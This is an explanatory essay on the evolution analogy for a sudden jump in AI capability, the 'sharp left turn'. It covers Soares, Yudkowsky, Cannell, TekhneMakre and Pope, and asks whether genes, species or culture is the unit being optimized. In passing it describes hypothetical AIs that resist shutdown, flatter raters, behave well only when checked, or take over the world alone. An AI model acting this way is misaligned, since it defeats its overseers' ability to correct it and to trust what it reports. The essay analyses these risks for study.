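# Genes, organisms or cultures: which optimizer the evolution analogy for sudden AI capability jumps relies on

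## The argument from human evolution and the units it can use

The evolution analogy is an argument about the risks of advanced AI. It compares natural selection, which produced the human brain, with the training that produces AI systems, because both can build a capable mind without anyone designing it piece by piece. Human abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards, and humans did not use them mainly to spread their genes. People who find the analogy convincing expect AI abilities to leap in a similar way, and the resulting systems to pursue something other than what their developers trained them for. Critics and defenders have argued about this for years, often misunderstanding each other because some use "evolution" to mean competition among genes, some how a whole species fares, and others the growth of human culture.

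### Soares's version

Nate Soares made a much-discussed version of the argument in 2022, in *A central AI alignment problem*. It builds on "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons for pessimism by his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares guesses that some team will eventually train an AI that generalizes, meaning that it does well on problems far removed from those in its training. It might master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world, probably without any training on its most impressive feats. He cites humans as a precedent, since they reached the Moon without first having to spend many generations "killing off the least-successful rocket engineers" to fit the human brain for the job.

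The other half of the argument concerns goals. Soares writes that "in the same stroke that its capabilities leap forward", the AI's alignment (the match between what it pursues and what its makers intended) will turn out to be shallow. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Both habits served their genetic fitness, though no ape could have worked out why. Humans can work it out, and could in principle eat and mate only when they calculated that it would increase their fitness. Instead they invented condoms, and they resist anyone who tries to take away their enjoyment of good food. Soares calls the AI version of this event the *sharp left turn*, in which an AI's capabilities suddenly generalize to many new domains while its alignment does not.

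Soares argues that competence generalizes more readily than goals because very different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately. Training therefore pulls a system towards general competence from many directions, while nothing pulls as strongly towards any particular goal. Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry by feedback. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to false predictions, but it does not correct a goal that agrees with the training objective on every case the developers test and departs from it elsewhere. Soares imagines a company that trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games, as practice for accepting shutdown, and also trains it not to persuade itself that bad situations are unlikely. After the left turn, the AI still applies the lesson about wishful thinking but starts trying to avoid shutdown.

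This reasoning could be stated without any biology. Evolution serves as its one observed case, "the one real example of intelligence being developed we have to look at", and the argument relies on it heavily. Soares says he will not count an AI's good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way, and he concedes that this leaves sceptics with little that could change their minds before it is too late. As evidence that the human case was sudden, he points to airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, on which humans with machines surpassed every other animal. He adds that humans did this without redesigning their own brains, so an AI would not need recursive self-improvement to make a similar jump. He also lists, without rebutting them there, the replies he usually hears: that natural selection was not a very intelligent optimizer, that humans were not so far above the evolutionary trend,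 and that the real cause was the invention of culture, which nothing inside an existing culture can repeat.

### The terms

*Natural selection* happens when inherited differences affect how many descendants organisms leave. In English industrial towns, soot darkened the trees, birds ate the pale peppered moths that now stood out, and dark moths became the majority. A *gene variant*, or allele, is one of the versions of a gene that can occupy the same place in the genome, such as the one for dark wings or the one for pale wings.

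The *relative frequency* of a variant is its share of all the copies at that place in the genome, not its total number of copies. The two can move in opposite directions. A variant that goes from 100 copies out of 1,000 to 200 out of 4,000 has doubled in number, but its relative frequency has fallen from 10 to 5 per cent.

*Inclusive genetic fitness* is an organism's effect on the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and through relatives who share those genes. A childless woman who keeps her sister's children alive through a famine increases her inclusive genetic fitness, because each niece or nephew shares on average a quarter of her genes by descent.

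The central term on the AI side is *gradient descent*, the training method that repeatedly adjusts a network's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) in the direction that lowers its measured error or raises its reward. Masanori Hanada's *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) compares it to a ball on uneven ground in the dark, where the ball's position stands for the weights and the height of the ground for the error. Someone who cannot see the lowest point can still find a low one by repeatedly letting the ball roll a little and stopping it. Each step replaces a weight θ with θ − ε·∂J/∂θ, where J is the error, ∂J/∂θ is the slope of the error at the present weight, and ε is a small number that sets the length of the step. For a network with a single weight and an error of θ², the slope at θ = 3 is 6, so with ε = 0.1 the weight moves to 2.4 and the error drops from 9 to 5.76. As Hanada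 notes, the method finds a point lower than its surroundings, which may not be the lowest overall.

Calling natural selection and gradient descent optimizers means that they repeatedly keep changes that score well by some measure, not that they want anything.

Natural selection and gradient descent can both produce something that then acts or learns by itself. Writers call selection and gradient descent *outer processes*, and use *inner process* for what they produce, such as a hunter's brain planning tomorrow's route or a trained chess program choosing its next move. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a narrower pair of terms. Its "base optimizer" is the training algorithm, and its "mesa-optimizer" is a trained model that itself searches among possible outputs or plans for those that do best by some standard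 it contains. Many products of optimization don't search, such as a bottle cap, which keeps water in because a designer looked for a shape that would. According to the paper, plants mostly run on heuristics that selection favoured, whereas humans make plans and can therefore do things entirely new to the evolutionary process, such as building computers.

### Two inferences in one argument

Soares's phrase "same stroke" combines two inferences, though neither conclusion follows from the other. The *jump inference* goes from "human capabilities rose suddenly on an evolutionary timescale" to "AI capabilities will rise suddenly during or after training". The *divergence inference* goes from "humans do not pursue genetic fitness" to "AIs will not pursue what training selected for".

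Hubinger and colleagues illustrate divergence without a jump in capability with a thought experiment about mazes. Developers reward an agent for reaching doors, and every door in the training mazes is red. "Go to the door" and "go to the red thing" earn the same reward, so training cannot distinguish them. The developers then put the agent in mazes with blue doors and some red objects. It may go to the doors, but it may also navigate competently to the red objects. In that case, its goal has diverged from the one its developers rewarded, even though it has not become any better at mazes.

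A jump without divergence is also conceivable. A species could become vastly more intelligent and use all of its new intelligence to raise descendants. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, thinks something close to this happened to humans. For AI, Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, discusses the jump and the divergence under separate headings. He denies that human evolution gives any reason to expect a leap in AI capabilities, but allows that one could happen for other reasons, for instance once AI systems contribute more to AI research than people do. He expects alignment techniques to mostly keep working through such a leap.

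There is still a connection, which Steven Byrnes (2025) describes well in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. People who can invent things change their own surroundings, so drives that led to sensible behaviour in the Africa of 100,000 years ago now operate among ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. A big jump in ability introduces many such novelties at once, and motives that used to coincide with fitness can stop doing so. Yudkowsky's chronology fits this. He puts farming some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year human takeoff, and even farming did not immediately break the link with reproductive fitness. The break came later, when contraception and much other technology appeared together, too quickly for selection to keep up.

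That is a reason to think a jump makes divergence more likely, or at least easier to see. It is also an extra premise about how goals behave when circumstances change, which can happen slowly too. A jump certainly adds danger, because people have time to notice and retrain a weak system whose goal has drifted a little. But evidence against the inference to a jump does not automatically count against the inference to divergence, or the reverse. Someone who decides that the human jump had a cause with no counterpart in AI must still explain why humans use condoms when evolution selected for reproduction.

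### Four places to fill

To draw either inference from human history, a writer has to say what corresponds to what. Four things need naming on the evolutionary side, and each needs a partner in AI. Soares's own choices are roughly these:

| Place in the analogy | Human evolution | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The optimizer | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
| What it selects for | Inclusive genetic fitness | Low error or high reward in training |
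| What it produces | Humans | A trained model |
| What made the jump | A general intelligence that chimpanzees lack | Competence that generalizes far beyond training |

The entries in the middle column are ambiguous. "Natural selection" doesn't specify what is being selected, and "humans" might mean the mind of one person or the species as a whole. The *optimizing unit* is the entity or process (gene, organism, species, trait, learning brain, culture) that a version of the analogy treats as doing the optimizing or as being optimized, and those two roles are easy to confuse. Treating genes as the unit means that selection among gene variants does the optimizing, not that genes themselves search for anything. A brain can appear in the table as the product or as the optimizer, because selection produced it and it also learns.

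A reader of Soares's post asked whether raising a child would count as a real example of intelligence being developed. If it does, the optimizer could be *lifetime learning*, meaning what a single brain learns between birth and death, none of which is written into the genome. There would then be billions of examples rather than Soares's "one real example".

What selection selects for is also unsettled. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the optimist points out that a farmer breeds cows for milk, though a pedant could insist that he is "really" breeding them for fitness. She argues that if we describe nature the way we describe the farmer, selection optimized humans to mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease. People still want most of those things, so the gap between what selection favoured and what humans pursue looks much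 smaller.

The conclusion depends on what fills each role in the analogy. In the gene-level version, selection among gene variants is the optimizer, relative frequency is what it selects for, an individual human mind is the product, and that mind's general intelligence is the capability that jumped. Both inferences then have a human precedent, since human minds did leap ahead and hardly anyone tries to make their own gene variants more common.

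If the analogy uses species, the optimizer is selection among whole species, the target is the number of gene copies a species keeps in existence, and the product is *Homo sapiens*. Human intelligence again made the jump, but humans no longer diverge from the target, because by Cannell's reckoning they score more than 10,000 times higher on it than a typical great ape species.

If the unit is culture, selection for fitness still builds the brains, and each brain still has to learn from scratch, but the jump came from *cumulative culture*, the knowledge that each generation learns from the last by teaching and imitation and then adds to. Culture preserved learning that would otherwise have been lost when people died. The inference to a sudden jump in AI is now the one in difficulty, because Pope sees no comparable loss in AI training that a sudden change could stop.

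How much this matters depends on what the analogy is for. Hubinger and colleagues present it as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. One sound version of the analogy in which an outer process produced an inner one with other goals is enough to show that this *can* happen, whatever the other versions imply. Soares and Yudkowsky use the analogy to forecast what AI will do by default, so their version must also resemble the way people build AI. Byrnes is much more worried about a sharp left turn than Pope is, but he agrees with Pope that evolution itself is a poor match for how people build AI. The remaining questions are whether the argument needs one particular version of the analogy, and whether there is any reason to prefer that version apart from the conclusion it supports.

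## Genes as the optimizer and individual minds as its product

Yudkowsky, Soares and the pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre have all defended the gene-level version of the analogy. In this version, the optimizer is selection among gene variants within the human lineage, and the product is an individual mind. TekhneMakre ended up defending a weaker claim than the argument's original one.

### How one criterion produced many desires

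In *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences that predates the term "sharp left turn" by years, Yudkowsky asks why people are not obsessed with inclusive genetic fitness. People who were would choose food and sex purely by calculating the effect on their fitness, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets reduced it. He thinks such people are possible. An animal that wants descendants, and knows that starving will prevent them, will eat even without a separate drive to do so, which answers the occasional objection that it would starve.

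Yudkowsky argues that selection produced no creature with reproduction as its one explicit goal because brains learned from reward for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. An animal can't work out that fat eaten in autumn will help it to have offspring the next summer. Selection could, however, favour genes for a brain to which fat tastes good, and the animal then only had to learn where to find more of it. When hominids became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding. Replacing all those rewards with one explicit goal would have meant rebuilding the whole system. It would also have required knowledge of what causes reproductive success, which biologists acquired only in the last century. Selection on a single criterion therefore produced many separate desires.

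In the essay, Yudkowsky counts as many evolutions as there are species, since foxes evolve to catch rabbits while rabbits evolve to escape foxes. Within a species, he says, only genetic differences matter. A chimpanzee shares 95 per cent of a person's genes, but this doesn't lead selection to favour people who help chimpanzees. Selection acts on the genes that vary within one breeding population, and a sister shares half of those. Evolution therefore optimizes for a gene's relative frequency rather than its total number of copies.

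Yudkowsky described the resulting behaviour in a companion essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. Human taste buds suit a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but people now use them in a world of cheap chocolate. This part of the argument is fairly orthodox. A commenter on one of Soares's posts traces it to Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped to found evolutionary psychology in the late 1980s. They proposed that animals decide using specialized adaptations that respond to food, mates or kin, rather than by maximizing fitness.

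### Soares's two claims

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (2022) responded to disputes over the title's claim by splitting it into claims of different strength. The weak one is that humans don't literally optimize for genetic fitness and regularly trade it off against other things. The strong one is that if an AI valued goodness the way humans value genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

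Soares relies on thought experiments for the weak claim. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of scenery and art with a module that serves your fitness equally well through mechanical reasoning, and to adjust your attractiveness to mates so that it doesn't fall. Soares would refuse, and he expects his readers to refuse too. In another, your children are going to move from biological bodies to silicon. He asks whether you would protest that this destroyed almost everything of value because they would no longer have genomes.

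Some of these cases are stronger evidence than others. Someone whose drives served fitness perfectly might still refuse to let a stranger tamper with their brain, since such offers usually end badly in real life. The silicon children are stronger evidence, because a parent who is content with that outcome still loves their children but has entirely given up passing on their genes. Soares concedes that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase fitness, since selection would probably have found it already. *Some humans are fitness maximizers* is a rebuttal, but its author marked it as deprecated after discussion in the comments.

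Soares admits that the strong claim is less obvious than the weak one. People love their children, so one might hope that an AI would care about human welfare at least that much. He replies that goals which nearly coincide in ordinary circumstances diverge when something optimizes hard for one of them, because the best outcomes by different standards tend to be extreme in different ways. The usual objection, he reports, is that an AI with limited computing power, surrounded by others who treat it better if they can trust it, would face much the same pressures that made humans fair and cooperative. He calls this wishful thinking but leaves the argument for later.

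### The 2025 book and its supplement

The analogy is central to "You Don't Get What You Train For", the fourth chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases the core argument as saying that knowing what process shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in new circumstances. Nobody could easily have predicted ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception from knowing that selection favoured reproduction.

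In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain the mechanism using squirrels, which hoard nuts without planning to survive the winter and mate in spring. A squirrel that did plan might hide its nuts in better places, but it would need concepts of winter, eating and mating, and its ancestors had to survive the winter before their brains could hold such concepts. Selection kept the hoarding instinct because it was easy to stumble upon and it worked. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent also reinforces whatever most easily produces better-scoring behaviour, and may build unintended drives into a model along the way. They expect a superintelligence to pass through a stage with many such shallow drives and to inherit a mess of goals from it.

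*A lot of people want kids* responds to the objection that humans care about reproduction after all. It points out that people compete for promotions and university places far more than for chances to donate to sperm and egg banks, which have to pay their donors, and that most tyrants could have fathered thousands of children but never tried. It then describes a hypothetical treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery and makes the child immune to every illness, with no side effects. The page predicts that parents would be delighted with it, eventually almost everywhere. If so, parents value children and families rather than the genes that children have always carried until now. The page argues that an AI that cared about friendliness in the same way would sooner or later invent its own equivalent of birth control or DNA-free children, a substitute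 that satisfied its drive but did nothing for people.

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* contrasts natural selection with gradient descent. Natural selection had to fit everything it built into about 750 megabytes of DNA, much of it repetitive, and could add only a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent directly adjusts every one of a model's billions or trillions of parameters. Because of this difference, the paper argues against optimists that training shouldn't be expected to produce human-style honesty, even in a simulated tribe of hunter-gatherers. In its account, genes for being a real friend were a compact way to make an organism that looked like a good friend, since a genome has no room for a complete guide to lying. A large network has room for an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it doesn't need that shortcut.

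That position is reasonable, but it uses the analogy selectively. Yudkowsky and Soares keep the lesson that selecting for behaviour leaves motives open, and drop any expectation that the motives will resemble human ones. Yet the genome's limited capacity also helps explain why humans evolved a taste for sugar instead of a concept of nutrition. If gradient descent has far more capacity to work with, it is under less pressure to produce crude proxies. It might still produce them because they are easy to find early in training, and that part of the squirrel story doesn't depend on the size of the genome.

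### "Reality hits back"

So far this is an argument about goals. In the list that MIRI published in 2022, Yudkowsky connects it to a leap in capability. The connection depends on which kinds of mistakes get corrected.

Questions about what the world is like, or which action will bring about a given result, have roughly one right answer. A hunter who expects deer at the river at noon, when they come at dusk, goes home without food. Yudkowsky's phrase for this is "reality hits back". Because all true beliefs describe the same world, a correction in one area tends to fit with what the system has learned elsewhere. Yudkowsky adds that a relatively simple structure underlies all competent thinking, so an optimizer that finds it becomes competent in many areas at once.

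He thinks goals are different, because several can fit the training cases equally well, like the doors and the red things in the maze example. Each can also be coherent, so a mind that examines its own goal finds nothing to fix. In a world without ice cream, a hunter who eats fat because he likes it acts just as he would if he were calculating his number of descendants, and becoming cleverer later won't change his tastes. *Orthogonality*, in the book's supplement, makes the same point with imaginary aliens who want a prime number of stones in their nests and would still want that if they were more intelligent.

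Training can even reward the wrong goal. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that general capability usually lowers the error signal but alignment usually doesn't, because the training environment always contains faults that the developers missed. Suppose human raters regularly approve of a certain kind of false answer. A more capable model can learn to predict this mistake and score higher by giving such answers, whereas an honest model would lose points.

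Yudkowsky argues that a jump in competence leads to divergence because it takes a system into situations where goals that used to produce the same behavior now produce different behavior. The system's beliefs keep improving, because bad beliefs get in the way of any goal, but nothing similar corrects its goal.

The slogan "reality hits back" exaggerates the contrast, though. Selection does penalize goals that reduce fitness, because people who use contraception to stay childless don't pass on their genes. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky allows that another billion years of selection might produce true fitness maximizers. Humans escaped correction because they invented things much faster than selection could respond. AI developers can respond much faster than selection. They can notice that a model behaves badly in a new situation and retrain it, perhaps within weeks. The asymmetry is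 dangerous if capabilities leap ahead between one correction and the next, or if the model behaves well whenever anyone is checking. Otherwise, developers can still correct a goal that they haven't corrected yet.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes describes the optimists' reply that a robust motive to be helpful can guide an AI through a great variety of new situations. Pessimists don't deny this, but they doubt that training produced such a motive in the first place. The dispute is therefore about what training puts into the model, and evolution is supposed to be evidence about that.

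### Which evolution built humans

Cannell rejects this use of evolution because he counts humanity as a huge success measured by gene copies. In a 2023 written dialogue with Cannell, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre defended it mainly by asking which process designed humans.

TekhneMakre distinguishes two kinds of evolution. *General evolution* is the tendency of patterns that make themselves more common to dominate, whether they are genes, organisms or catchy ideas. If one had to give it an aim, it would be for there to be things that make many copies of themselves. *Lineage evolution* is the evolution of one species along a single branch of the tree of life, from the first life form, through each ancestor species, to that species today. At every step, human-lineage evolution promoted genes whose carriers were good at making those genes more common in the next generation.

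TekhneMakre argues that the vast majority of the optimization that designed humans took place in the human lineage, and that general evolution contributed very little. The dialogue contains no measurement of this, but it is plausible on a simple count, since selection acts on a lineage in every generation and whole species rarely replace one another. Where this optimization took place also matters for what was selected, because a variant can spread among humans even if it reduces the human population.

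Cannell replies with an analogy to corporations. Most innovation in a large company may come from competition among its own staff, but the company still mainly optimizes for profit. He says the source of the pressure is irrelevant unless it gives evolution a different target on which humans do badly. The relative target is arguably such a target, because nobody's genes gain on their rivals when the whole population grows.

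TekhneMakre's more interesting reply is that people who worry about how AI is built are worried about the criteria that developers or the training algorithm use from day to day to select which changes to keep, not the combined interests of everyone involved. Those changes accumulate into the finished system. The matching criterion in biology is whatever determined which gene variants survived in each generation of human ancestors, and the total amount of human DNA played no part in that.

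### Opportunities people turn down

TekhneMakre argues that human minds want something other than to spread their genes, since people pass up easy ways to do so. Few men are keen to donate sperm, and very many people who could raise children take care to avoid pregnancy when they have sex. TekhneMakre is also repulsed by the idea of a humanity made up only of copies of TekhneMakre, and hopes for a future in which increasing DNA copies no longer drives anything.

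Cannell considers this irrelevant. In many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce, and he estimates that among humans over half of women and perhaps under half of men do. Evolution runs many experiments in parallel, and most of them fail. In terms of selection, an animal that starves and a person who decides against having children have failed in the same way, although different organs were responsible.

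Low reproduction alone proves little about what a mind is trying to do, because an animal can try to reproduce and fail. A stag that loses every fight was still trying to mate. TekhneMakre's test is whether a person who simply tried to reproduce more would obviously have succeeded, and for many people the answer is yes. For example, a healthy man who lives near a sperm bank and never thinks of going in was not trying to spread his genes, since the attempt would have taken only an afternoon.

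Cannell's counterexamples include men who go to great lengths to donate sperm for little or no pay, some of whom have committed serious crimes to do it. He also cites Elon Musk, who is on course for a very high genetic score without seeming to aim for one. Cannell suggests that the brain usually works this way, nudging people towards reproduction without conscious planning. A brain that runs on 20 watts can't calculate the genetic consequences of every act, so a bundle of good proxies might be the best fitness optimizer it could contain. TekhneMakre accepts the extreme donors as counterexamples, along with women who choose to have a dozen children, but says there are very few such people. TekhneMakre rejects Musk as an example because a man optimizing hard for descendants would donate sperm as often as he could.

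Cannell's best point is about limited computing power, and it explains a lot, since people can't be expected to calculate the genetic effects of their everyday choices. It explains less well why an educated adult isn't interested in donating to a sperm bank, even though he can see without any elaborate calculation that donating could give him more children.

TekhneMakre and Cannell also disagree about whether humanity's population size is evidence of what people want. TekhneMakre considers it a by-product, because people build technology for their own reasons and the power it gives them yields more DNA for the time being. Cannell objects that "for the time being" assumes the future they are arguing about. TekhneMakre replies that people's stated and felt intentions are already part of the historical record. This seems right about present motives, but what people will do with much greater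 power remains a forecast.

### Selection-misalignment

Cannell insisted that evolution has a utility function, meaning a ranking of outcomes from better to worse, and that humans score highly on it. During the dialogue, TekhneMakre came to agree that calling humans "misaligned with evolution" doesn't really make sense, but for a different reason: evolution has no goals of the kind an agent has.

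The argument uses a computer program that searches for fast chip layouts. The program is an optimizer, since the layouts it finds are far faster than almost any random one. But it doesn't evaluate which long-run futures are good or act on the rest of the world. TekhneMakre says that it lacks an *agent-utility function*, the kind of goal that a general, strategic planner has. Humans have goals of this kind, such as wanting civilization to flourish long after they die. Evolution doesn't plan ahead, though it can produce organs such as the eye.

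TekhneMakre therefore separates two relations that the word "misalignment" had run together.

| | Values-misalignment | Selection-misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | An agent with goals of its own | A powerful process that selects for X and need not have goals |
| What it makes | Another agent | An agent that plans strategically across many domains |
| What goes wrong | The new agent tramples its maker's goals | The new agent pursues Y, which does not resemble X |
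| Evolution and humans | Does not apply, as evolution is not an agent | Applies to selection in the human lineage |

In selection-misalignment, an agent selected for X pursues Y, which is a good proxy for X under the conditions where selection took place. Outside those conditions, the agent keeps pursuing Y at the expense of X. TekhneMakre applies this to individual humans and to humanity as a whole, but only in relation to their own lineage, because general evolution did too little of the designing for anyone to be aligned or misaligned with it.

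Cannell was not persuaded. He points out that programmers write evolutionary algorithms with explicit fitness functions, and he considers the direction in which any optimizer pushes the world to be its utility function. Much of this disagreement is about a term. Both think that evolution pushes towards fitness and doesn't form plans. TekhneMakre wants the narrower term because AI developers do form plans and hope an AI will respect those plans.

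### What the weaker relation supports

The divergence inference still holds after the revision. It needs a process that selected for one thing and an agent that pursues another, but the process doesn't have to want anything. In this respect the revised analogy fits AI better, because gradient descent doesn't want anything either. Soares had conceded in 2022 that evolution isn't the sort of thing that can want, but this didn't reassure him. A powerful AI might find human wishes too incoherent to count as clear goals, much as humans see no clear goals in evolution.

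But people fear that AI will override *their* goals, which is values-misalignment, and evolution offers no example of that. Inferring values-misalignment from selection-misalignment takes a further premise, because a model can have either one without the other. Yudkowsky and Soares give sycophancy as a case of a model acquiring an unintended drive. Trainers often rewarded language models for flattering users, and the models learned to flatter. Such a model is pursuing roughly what training selected for, so the main failure is that the reward didn't match what the developers wanted. Conversely, a model that stayed honest although its raters rewarded flattery would be selection-misaligned, but its developers might welcome that.

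TekhneMakre does argue for the further premise. If developers could keep patching bad results and rewarding good ones indefinitely, the system might end up with their real values, but the same procedure could produce a very powerful AI without those values long before then. How likely this is depends on how well the developers choose their criteria and how soon they notice mistakes, whereas natural selection did not choose criteria or notice mistakes. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* responds to the 2025 book on this basis, comparing training to the selective breeding of animals for a particular task.

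The human case is also special in that rewards came before planning, and nobody had the concept of genetic fitness until long after people were able to act on it. A language model, by contrast, has read a great deal about honesty and kindness before anyone rewards it for being helpful. Humans still show that divergence can happen, and Yudkowsky's account of how it happened gives some reason to expect it again, but one case can't show how often it happens.

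Selection-misalignment, the gap between human motives and genetic fitness, doesn't support the inference to a sudden capability jump because it implies no particular speed. The "reality hits back" argument gives a reason for competence to spread into new areas, but that spread could be gradual. Yudkowsky's simple core of intelligence would make a jump more likely if an optimizer found the core all at once, but that is a separate claim about minds, and selection-misalignment is not evidence for it.

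Soares's example of the Moon landing shows that an optimizer can produce abilities far beyond anything it tested. It is weak evidence that such abilities appear suddenly, because people took tens of thousands of years to get from a brain fitted to foraging to a working rocket, while selection changed the brain comparatively little. Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that ancestral brains improved smoothly, and that the improvement mattered little until culture let each generation keep what the last had learned.

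## Species or selected traits as the unit, on which humans count as aligned

In the gene-level version of the analogy, a man who never thinks of visiting a sperm bank is evidence that selection for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. Under two other choices of unit, humans count as aligned. Cannell judges the human species as a whole, which has multiplied enormously regardless of whether individual men visit sperm banks. Kaj Sotala describes selection as favouring particular traits, such as a taste for sweet food or a wish for children, and most people still have them. Both are replies to the divergence inference. Cannell accepts that human abilities leapt ahead but argues that alignment kept up.

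### A score for the species

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts copies of the genes that define a species. An extinct species scores 0, and Cannell sets the scale so that a typical great ape species scores 1. Humans score more than 10,000, roughly the ratio of eight billion people to a few hundred thousand chimpanzees.

Cannell accuses Soares of the "naive engineer fallacy", which means criticizing one detail of a design while ignoring how well the whole performs. The detail Soares criticizes is that human brains don't reason about genetic fitness. Cannell thinks a brain that only reasoned about fitness would probably have been a stupid design, and that selection built several layers of protection instead. One layer consists of people who consciously want many descendants, such as the old nobility with their talk of bloodlines. If the other layers began to fail too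 often, these people's genes would become more common.

Cannell held that individual failures don't matter, which TekhneMakre disputed, but his view fits this way of scoring. Selection even depends on such failures, because no gene variant could gain on another if everyone left the same number of descendants.

In a real failure, Cannell says, a species would become so intelligent that it lost interest in reproducing and died out. If this happened often, archaeologists might have found the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or by the ancestors of elephants, but they have found none. Cannell admits that nobody would be here to notice if our own ancestors had failed in this way, and a reader added that the missing ruins could just mean that such intelligence is rare. That seems the likelier explanation. Only one species is known to have developed advanced technology, so there is only one case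 to learn from, and its outcome is still unknown.

### Many minds or one

A population can do well by a standard that few of its members care about. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell explains this by the way large numbers reduce variance. Across millions of people, many of the differences between their goals cancel out, while what the goals have in common remains.

Suppose each person feels a push of 0.1 towards having children, which everyone shares, plus a personal push of typical size 1 that may go either way. In any one person, the personal push is typically ten times as large as the shared one. In an average over 10,000 people whose personal pushes are independent, the personal part shrinks by a factor of 100, the square root of the number of people, to about 0.01. The shared part is still 0.1, so it is now about ten times as large as the personal part.

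Cannell expects something similar if many AI systems share power and each is at least slightly inclined to serve people. But the systems' errors only average out if they are independent. A million copies of one trained model all have the same flaws, so running more copies won't average them out.

Cannell also concedes that his comparison breaks down if the first AI to cross some threshold suddenly takes over the world, which he compares to one medieval person conquering the world by magic. He gives a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the world this person created would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness, and he regards the remaining risk as high. He thinks a takeover by one AI is unlikely because of how engineers select designs. The concession is still large, because Soares's original scenario has a single AI that threatens the whole world more or less by itself, and anyone who expects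 that scenario has little reason to be reassured by the success of *Homo sapiens*.

Cannell also sets a low standard for success, which is any outcome short of extinction or something close to it. One reader guessed that even a future that went well for humans would reach only about 1 per cent of the maximum score on evolution's measure, and asked whether that counted as failure. Cannell replied that nobody calls the world's richest person a failure at being rich for owning $100 billion when the maximum might be $100 trillion. That is a fair answer to people who predict that AI will kill everyone, but a weaker one to people who worry that AI will leave humanity alive and take nearly everything else.

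### Grace's broader measure

Katja Grace uses a measure broader than gene copies in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), one of the posts that Byrnes reviews in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. In her broad sense of the term, natural selection favours anything that tends to exist, including genes, ideas that stay in people's heads, tools that are easy to copy and rocks at the bottom of mountains. She opens with the usual complaint, which considers only genes, that if people cared about spreading them, they would use the wealth of this age to raise families of fifty children instead of spending it on pampered dogs and elegant sitting rooms.

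By that standard, Grace thinks humanity may be doing astonishingly well. It could destroy itself, but it also has a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading to other galaxies. She finds this hard to explain, because one might have expected crude urges that worked in 200,000 BC to be useless by now, and a species is very unlikely to take over the universe by accident.

One reader of Grace's post objected that humans' pursuit of survival is less surprising if almost any goal gives a reason to survive and gain resources. Someone who wants to write operas for a thousand years has to stay alive that long, whether or not they care about existence for its own sake. The reader said they would be much more optimistic about AI if people only wanted from it something that nearly any AI would pursue anyway. Another reader thought Grace's argument supports the prediction that AI will be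 good at surviving, but not that it will do what its developers trained it to do.

The same objection applies to Cannell's count if population growth was, as TekhneMakre argued, a by-product of technology. Technology explains much of the growth, but not all of it. A species that could farm and cure diseases but had no interest in children would not have grown to eight billion, so the count is some evidence that people want something close to reproduction, though it can't show how close.

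A species can score high on a measure of evolutionary success without being unusually devoted to spreading its genes, as cattle do. A reader who sided with Cannell proposed measuring success by a species' total body mass. Only cattle do better than humans on this measure, because humans breed them for food. Cattle also far outnumber great apes.

### What spreads within a species

The count itself is also a problem, since selection within a species doesn't favour a larger total. In the comments on Cannell's post, TekhneMakre described two imaginary genes. Gene A helps its carriers reproduce more than their neighbours, but every copy of it slightly reduces everyone's reproduction. Gene B makes its carriers reproduce less than their neighbours, but every copy slightly increases everyone's reproduction. Gene A takes over and gene B disappears, even if this drives the species extinct.

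Suppose, using invented numbers, that carriers of gene A have 5 per cent more offspring than non-carriers around them, but that everyone's number of offspring falls by up to 20 per cent as the gene spreads. Carriers do better than non-carriers at every stage, so eventually everyone carries the gene. Ordinary selection has then lowered the species' score, because each organism has 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 times as many offspring as its ancestors had before the gene appeared.

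One reader of Cannell's post objected that relative frequency can't be the right measure, because a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would score perfectly as long as all ten survivors carried it. Other commenters replied that selection does work this way and has no special mechanism for avoiding extinction. Cannell's own answer to the two genes was that groups ruined by a gene like A lose out to other groups, but this depends on how strong selection between groups is. TekhneMakre's other complaint, which applies however strong group selection is, was that any search will count as successful if one waits for it to produce an extreme result and then calls that result its target.

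However, Cannell's measure is the one that falling birth rates affect. If every couple had half as many children, no gene's relative frequency would change, but the number of copies would soon start to fall. In 2023 a reader defended Cannell by noting that women worldwide had 2.3 children on average, more than the 2.1 usually given as the *replacement level*, at which each generation is as large as the last.

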